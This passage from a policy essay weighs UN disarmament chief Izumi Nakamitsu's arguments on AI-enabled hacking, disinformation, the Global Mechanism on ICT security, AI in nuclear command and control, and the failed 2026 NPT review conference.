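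In October 2025, it would have been fair to forecast that AI could make outdated encryption cheaper to break. Nakamitsu's claim was too broad then and still is. She may have confused two threats, since she had just named AI and quantum technology side by side, and a large enough quantum computer would break RSA outright. The situation could still change. A panel of 21 cryptographers has published an initial assessment of findings by Anthropic on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the leading replacements for RSA, and a serious weakness there would matter more than another factoring record. For now, a hacker with a good AI model would usually do better to look for a flaw in the software around the encryption.

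### Disinformation and trust between States

In 2021 Nakamitsu said that disinformation was damaging trust between governments. In Singapore she said only that AI can spread it. AI clearly can, since a chatbot can write a thousand versions of a false story as easily as one. But the security risk depends on whether people believe the stories, and she did not measure this in either speech.

To test her argument, researchers would have to compare the reach and persuasive effect of AI-made falsehoods with those of human-made ones. They would then have to show that governments trusted each other less as a result. Evidence on hacking cannot replace such research, because it is easy to see whether a program has crashed, while a change of mind is hard to detect and harder to trace to a cause. Her claim, as she presented it, is plausible, but the evidence on hacking neither supports nor refutes it.

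States also disagree about whether disinformation belongs in talks on cyber security. Security Council Report explains that some prefer the term "information security", which covers the content people see as well as the networks that carry it. While a rule against hacking power stations is useful to any government, a rule against harmful content may also give a government an excuse to silence its critics. In the 2021 debate, Kenya's minister wanted social media companies held accountable for fake news, according to the United Nations' *‘Explosive’ Growth of Digital Technologies Creating New Potential for Conflict*. Delegations that agree disinformation is a threat may therefore want different responses to it.

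### The working group and the Global Mechanism

Nakamitsu champions the UN's long-running negotiation on ICT security as the response to these threats. Russia argued in the 2021 debate that the General Assembly, where every State has a seat, should remain the main platform, and the negotiation has stayed there. An Assembly working group chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore finished its work in July 2025 and adopted its report by consensus.

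In Singapore, Nakamitsu listed the group's results. More than 115 States had joined a global directory of contacts, and the group had agreed eight confidence-building measures, steps to make States more predictable to one another. The directory is a modest tool, but it suits her 2021 warning well. A government that believes an attack is coming from a neighbour's territory can ask the neighbour before retaliating, whether or not AI wrote the code. By her figures, though, up to 40% of the UN's 193 members had not joined, and a contact may not tell the truth.

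The group also agreed to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2025. It decides by consensus. It holds a plenary every year, has two thematic groups for more detailed work, and will hold a review conference every five years, with UNODA as its secretariat (Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*).

Nakamitsu opened the organisational session on 30 March 2026 as temporary chair and oversaw the election of Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as the first chair. Two weeks earlier, UNODA had written to all States proposing López and treating silence as consent. Russia called the procedure unauthorised and said it had deprived other States of the chance to nominate someone, but did not block the election, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Nakamitsu thanked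 Russia for its restraint.

Nakamitsu sent a video message to the opening of the second Geneva Cyber Week on 4 May 2026. *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers Video Message* (2026), a notice from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), gives the event's theme as global cooperation in cyberspace but does not quote her.

### AI, companies and the Mechanism's scope

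The Mechanism has discussed AI but has so far not agreed on any rules for it. At the first substantive plenary, in July 2026, speakers called AI a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up operations and makes phishing and deepfakes more convincing. They also said it lowers the barrier to entry for attackers with few resources, a point Nakamitsu made about digital technology in 2021 but left out in Singapore. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* adds that delegations asked the Mechanism not to duplicate UN talks on the impact and governance of AI.

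That request is reasonable, since few governments have enough experts for two sets of meetings on one subject. But it also recreates the division that Nakamitsu complains about, because each forum may leave the problem of AI models that hack to the other. López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so she could connect the two forums herself, but her term as chair of the Mechanism ends in 2027.

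In an older dispute, Iran and Cuba want legally binding obligations on ICT security, while many others would rather carry out the voluntary norms that States have already accepted. A permanent body may reach agreement more slowly. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that the working group produced its results because its mandate was running out, and that a standing body will need another source of urgency. The biological weapons talks show that deadlines don't always produce agreement either. Still, if AI's hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow nearly sixfold between annual plenaries.

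Nakamitsu told her Singapore audience that States must engage the private sector, which is "largely driving this innovation forward". Moldova made a similar case at the organisational session, but Indonesia wanted outside participation to stay within established UN practice. In July several organisations faced objections to their accreditation. Some States complained that this shut out expertise, and others replied that the rules allow such objections and that they help keep politics out of the discussions.

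The events of 2026 support Nakamitsu on this point. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its chosen partners on 7 April, a week after the Mechanism's organisational session ended. Anthropic had decided who could use one of the strongest hacking tools yet built, and diplomats who want to influence such decisions will need to talk to the people who make them. They can do that without giving companies a vote, which Nakamitsu has not asked for.

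The first of the Mechanism's two thematic groups, led by Australia and Egypt, is the most obvious place to discuss AI because it covers emerging threats and the effect of new technology on critical infrastructure. The other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, covers ways to help States build the capacity to protect themselves. The campaign group Access Now asked the July plenary to make AI-related risks part of the Mechanism's future work, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. UNODA scheduled both groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026, the same week as the final session of the biological weapons talks.

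## Nuclear command, outer space and the case for updating arms control

Nakamitsu left out the danger that a hack could lead to war when she spoke in Singapore. She returned to it three weeks later, on 11 November 2025, in a keynote at a European Union conference on non-proliferation and disarmament in Brussels. The keynote, *The Disarmament Agenda* (Nakamitsu, 2025), is the fullest statement of her argument. It connects hacking, AI and nuclear weapons, then asks governments to rethink what "arms control" means. The connection she draws holds up fairly well, though it depends more on hacking than on AI. Her case for rethinking arms control consists mostly of questions.

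### Three routes to escalation

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a State decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Nakamitsu told the conference that a key concern was the convergence of digital technologies with existing weapons, "particularly nuclear arsenals". She described three ways this could go wrong:

1. Hostile cyber activity in peacetime raises tensions between nuclear-armed States and makes a conventional war between them more likely.
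2. Someone hacks or spoofs a nuclear system (spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one). The State misreads what is happening, and may even use a weapon inadvertently.
3. A State builds AI into its nuclear command and control, which leaves less time for decisions.

She spent one sentence on each and did not connect them. An invented crisis, purely as an illustration, shows how they might combine.

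States A and B both have nuclear weapons and dispute a border. One winter, hackers cut the power to several of A's cities. A blames B, B denies it, and both move troops forward. Nobody has touched a nuclear system yet, but a clash is now possible. A few days later, A's missile-warning centre loses the feed from one satellite, while another seems to show launches from B's territory. Someone has spoofed the signal, perhaps B or a third party that wants a war. A's officers can't tell whether they are looking at a fault, a trick or an attack. A also has an AI system that combines radar and satellite data. Within seconds, before engineers can check the satellite, it rates an attack as probable and lists possible replies. A's president has perhaps ten minutes to decide, and suspects that B has a similar system and won't wait.

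The escalation could stop at any step. The power cut might not lead to troop movements, A's radars might contradict the satellite, and the president might hold off. Nakamitsu did not estimate how likely any of this is. A chain of several unlikely steps is less likely than any one of them, but even a small chance of nuclear use matters.

Only the third route requires AI. The first is escalation in the older sense, and the second needs a competent hacker. AI makes both more likely to the extent that it makes hacking easier, though States' nuclear systems are presumably much better guarded than the simulated networks in the 2026 tests.

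AI in nuclear command and control doesn't necessarily leave leaders less time to decide, although Nakamitsu said that it "compresses decision-making timelines", as if this were already happening. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, and a system that sorts warning data in seconds could give a president more time to think. The danger comes from how people use it. If each side expects the other to act sooner, both will hurry. Officers may also trust the machine's answer too readily, which is known as automation bias. The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a group of experts who advise the Secretary-General, warned of faster decisions and automation bias in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025).

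The Board wrote of the "potential integration" of AI into nuclear command, more cautious wording than Nakamitsu's. Robin Geiss of UNIDIR was closer to her in October 2026, when he said the margin for human judgment was "increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain. But he also said it was difficult to assess how close machines are to acting outside human control, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). These are informed judgements, and nuclear secrecy makes it hard to get measurements like those from the biology trial or the hacking tests.

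### Keeping the decision in human hands

Nakamitsu's demand is that all nuclear-armed States agree that decisions on nuclear weapons "remain in human hands, not machines". She attributed it to Guterres.

The demand is worth making, since a pledge that humans will decide is easy to give and rules out the worst design. But in the invented crisis a human does decide: the president has ten minutes, false data and a machine's recommendation. A pledge about who decides would not improve the information or allow more time to check it. It would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no nuclear power is likely to show them the software between its sensors and its president.

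More specific ideas came from the UN Youth4Disarmament Forum, which Nakamitsu's office hosted in New York in October 2025. The participants, mostly early in their careers, wanted nuclear-armed States to keep AI out of launch authorisation and to isolate early-warning systems from launch systems. They also proposed a binding pledge, under the Global Mechanism, not to hack anyone's nuclear command and control, and the separation of nuclear from conventional command systems, so that an attack on an army's communications doesn't look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. UNODA notes that these views are not necessarily its own. The proposals fit the second route better than the human-control pledge does.

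The first recommendation in Nakamitsu's speech had little to do with AI. She recalled that Cold War rivals notified each other of missile launches, exercises and troop movements, agreed how to handle incidents at sea, and kept communication channels open for crises. She wanted States to explore similar measures now, covering everything from conventional forces to nuclear arsenals and taking account of new technologies. Geiss pointed to a recent proposal for a similar arrangement in which the United States and China would alert each other to AI safety problems that could threaten national security.

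### Satellites and a thin record

The false warning in the example reaches A through its satellites. Armed forces increasingly depend on satellites for early warning, navigation, surveillance, targeting and communications, according to the 2025 United Nations report on science and technology. A satellite is also a computer, and people on the ground control it by radio through other computers, so an attacker may be able to disable it or corrupt the data it sends without firing anything. The same satellite may serve both an army in the field and the officers watching for missiles, in which case an attack aimed at the army would also stop the officers from seeing a launch.

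According to the same report, several States are developing ground-based equipment to disrupt satellite services. "Cognitive electronic warfare" uses AI to sense surrounding signals and adapt jamming as they change. This is convergence in the strict sense, and it could make interference harder to stop. The report gives no example of its use against a warning satellite.

Physical threats to satellites can also come from dual-use technology. Some missile defences that hit their targets above the atmosphere can also strike satellites in low orbit. A satellite that approaches another to inspect or repair it could damage it instead, and the other satellite's owner might not know which was intended until after contact. International law bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the General Assembly has called on States to commit not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but neither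 measure covers jammers on the ground.

On the public record, very little of this is Nakamitsu's own argument. She did not mention satellites or outer space in Brussels. On 26 November 2025 she sent a video message to a Manila workshop of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue centred on South-East Asia. UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu delivered a video message* (2025) gives the date, the place and the subject, peace and security in outer space, but nothing that she said. Eight days later she spoke at a conference in New York that UNODA ran with South Korea. UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers Remarks at the 24th ROK-UN Joint Conference* (2025) gives the subject as the changing security of outer space and does not quote her either.

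In her First Committee speech that October, Nakamitsu named preventing an arms race in space as part of her office's work but did not elaborate. The Advisory Board listed AI, ICTs and outer space applications among its critical convergences. The case for including satellites is therefore reasonable, but it comes mainly from the Board and the Secretary-General's report.

### Rules that fall behind

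Nakamitsu said in Brussels that today's challenges are "evolving faster than the norms and rules meant to restrain ...". They are also linked, she said, so "a mistake in one domain can trigger escalation in another". She therefore concluded that governments should consider whether they need to rethink arms control, starting with what the term means.

"This is not an argument for abandoning the existing architecture," Nakamitsu said, and called for new tools, norms and partnerships to strengthen it. She thought AI itself might be one of those tools, because it could help overcome technical barriers to verifying disarmament.

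Nakamitsu did not say what the new thinking would contain. She asked how arms control can work when dual-use technology makes verification harder, when non-State actors exploit gaps between rules, and when the line between nuclear and other strategic threats blurs. Her stated aim was to get people working on these problems now, so that they would have ideas ready when relations between States improve. This is sensible, but she made no proposal specific enough to accept or reject.

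Five weeks earlier, she had told the First Committee that advances in technology, AI above all, were "far outpacing governance efforts". Progress on autonomous weapons since then fits that description. In November 2026, after years of talks, States committed to developing rules by 2028, and Russian opposition weakened even that agreement, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But slow governance and governance divided by domain are different problems. A single body responsible for every domain could be just as slow, especially if it needed everyone's consent. In the October speech, Nakamitsu herself cited the Global Mechanism, which covers only one domain, as evidence that States can still make progress.

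Newsweek Japan's *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?") introduces an interview she gave a year later, on 21 September 2026. The magazine describes her strong sense of crisis that AI is advancing just as rivalry between the great powers makes the world less secure. The emphasis there is on the timing of these two trends, which can make each other worse even without a gap between UN forums.

### "The same for less"

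The UN was short of cash and cutting back, and in the October 2025 speech Nakamitsu also warned delegates that the Secretariat could not deliver "the same for less".

This is hard to reconcile with the Brussels speech, because new tools and partnerships need staff and her office was already making what she called very difficult decisions about staffing. UNIDIR, which would supply much of the expertise, was in a similar position. The United States suspended its funding in early 2025 and only partly restored it. The institute lost a net $1.3 million, abolished three posts and had less capacity for its work on the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Advisory Board's report to the United Nations. The UN's regular budget paid for only two of its 78 positions, and the director expected to lose that support too. The Board backed raising the UN's annual subsidy from $0.7 million to $2.1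 million, but the increase would arrive in January 2027 at the earliest.

These sums are tiny compared with the $2.7 trillion that Nakamitsu said the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. But UNODA cannot draw on military budgets, so any proposal that adds to its work has to compete for funding with its existing work.

### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments had an early chance to prove Nakamitsu wrong at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's members hold this conference about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, but they failed to do so in 2015 and 2022. In Brussels, Nakamitsu said a third failure in a row would threaten "the regime's very credibility" and eventually hollow out the treaty.

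The third failure came in May 2026. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conference deadlocked over Iran, much as the previous two had over other regional issues. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, pointed instead to the actions of Israel and the United States in an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*. Moscow did not regard the conference's failure to produce a document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that divisions remained six months later in all three of the treaty's areas: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

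The conference also failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, despite the growing debate about it, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). This partly supports Nakamitsu's case, because it confirms that the main nuclear forum is not dealing with a risk she had put before it. But the delegates had a forum and four weeks together, and they fell out over Iran. Better links between the NPT and the cyber talks would not have prevented that. If anything, the result is a reason to discuss AI in nuclear command in a forum where a regional dispute can't block the discussion. Goodman similarly argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they can't ignore them.

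Some of the discussion has moved to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a newer agreement that bans the weapons outright. Speakers at a forum before the treaty's first review conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. No nuclear-armed State has joined the treaty, so its members can't decide how nuclear command systems are built.

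### A new body, better links or better enforcement

The most ambitious option is a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology for threats to peace. The Advisory Board considered the idea in 2025 and decided that it needed further discussion. This was cautious for a board that had spent two years on the subject and called existing talks on convergence "fragmented and insufficient". Monitoring is also weaker than making rules. In the invented crisis, such a body could have described the risk, but A and B would still have had to agree to act on it.

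The Board preferred links between existing forums. It recommended regular meetings among the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies that serve different disarmament treaties. It also wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss general principles, to draft guidance on new technologies, including their convergence. The Secretary-General's 2025 report observed that combinations of technologies had received less attention than individual technologies, and recommended that States identify forums to discuss them.

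The meetings of chairs are the best value of these because they would cost very little and would let someone who knows what AI can do in biology hear from someone who knows what it can do to a satellite. The Commission is less promising. It took up emerging technologies for 2024 to 2026, but in April 2026, the last year of that cycle, Ebo was addressing an informal session, which is not well suited to agreeing a text.

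Without waiting for a treaty, UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It planned to launch a forum there in October for governments, companies and researchers working on military AI. ABC News found Geiss vague about what the forum would do. The centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry, reasoning that companies' design choices help determine whether a military system is reliable. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a similar idea from a new initiative, whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before early choices become hard to reverse. Acting early keeps rules from arriving too late, but nobody yet knows which choices will matter, and companies can ignore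 voluntary guidelines.

Enforcement is the third option, and its value depends on the route. States have already accepted voluntary norms on ICTs, so the obvious task for peacetime hacking is to get them to comply. There is no dedicated pledge on attacks against nuclear command to enforce, and Nakamitsu is still asking for one on AI in nuclear decisions. An agreement among the nine States with nuclear weapons, or even among two or three of them, would do more to address these last two routes than a new committee of all 193 UN member States.

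### Objections from Russia, China and campaigners

Russia defended the General Assembly's role in the cyber talks, but in October 2025 it told the First Committee that there were no convincing arguments for limiting weapons that use AI, according to *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025). It also said that appeals to humanity and public conscience were not sufficient grounds for further restrictions. The United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Both governments were rejecting the rules themselves, wherever States might write them, so neither links nor a new body would satisfy them. Both then helped to fund UNIDIR's centre, which suggests they will accept a place to talk, provided it can't bind them.

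Chinese ambassador Shen Jian raised a different concern in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (2025). He supported regulating military uses of AI but insisted that non-proliferation must not undermine any country's right to peaceful technology, and he urged governments to lift "undue export control measures". Another Chinese official, Sun Xiaobo, said that weapons must remain under human control and that the authority of existing arms control bodies "must be strengthened, not weakened", according to *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (China Daily, 2026).

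China has an obvious interest in objecting, since such controls target it, but its objection bears directly on convergence. If ordinary AI becomes dangerous when someone combines it with biology or a missile, then almost any advanced computer or laboratory instrument could qualify for restriction. Anyone who uses Nakamitsu's argument to justify export controls needs to explain where the controls would stop. She seems aware of the problem, since she has told African governments that biosecurity laws must not hold back science.

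Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, objects on opposite grounds, arguing in an editorial that preventing violence and repairing past harm should be the only priority. Acheson reports that most States in those 2025 debates pleaded for an end to wars being fought with existing weapons, and cites a Red Cross count of more than 130 conflicts worldwide. Acheson still considers the risks of military AI inherent in the technology, and rejects the idea that "responsible" use can remove them.

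This is hard to dispute as a claim about where people are dying now, and it is a good argument against any new UN body that would take staff from work on landmines or small arms. It is a weaker argument against a hotline or a pledge not to hack nuclear systems, which would need few staff and would guard against a war that could kill far more people than current wars. Nakamitsu also shares some of the complaint. She listed rising military spending as one of the five challenges in her Brussels speech, and it has since risen further, to almost $3 trillion in 2025.
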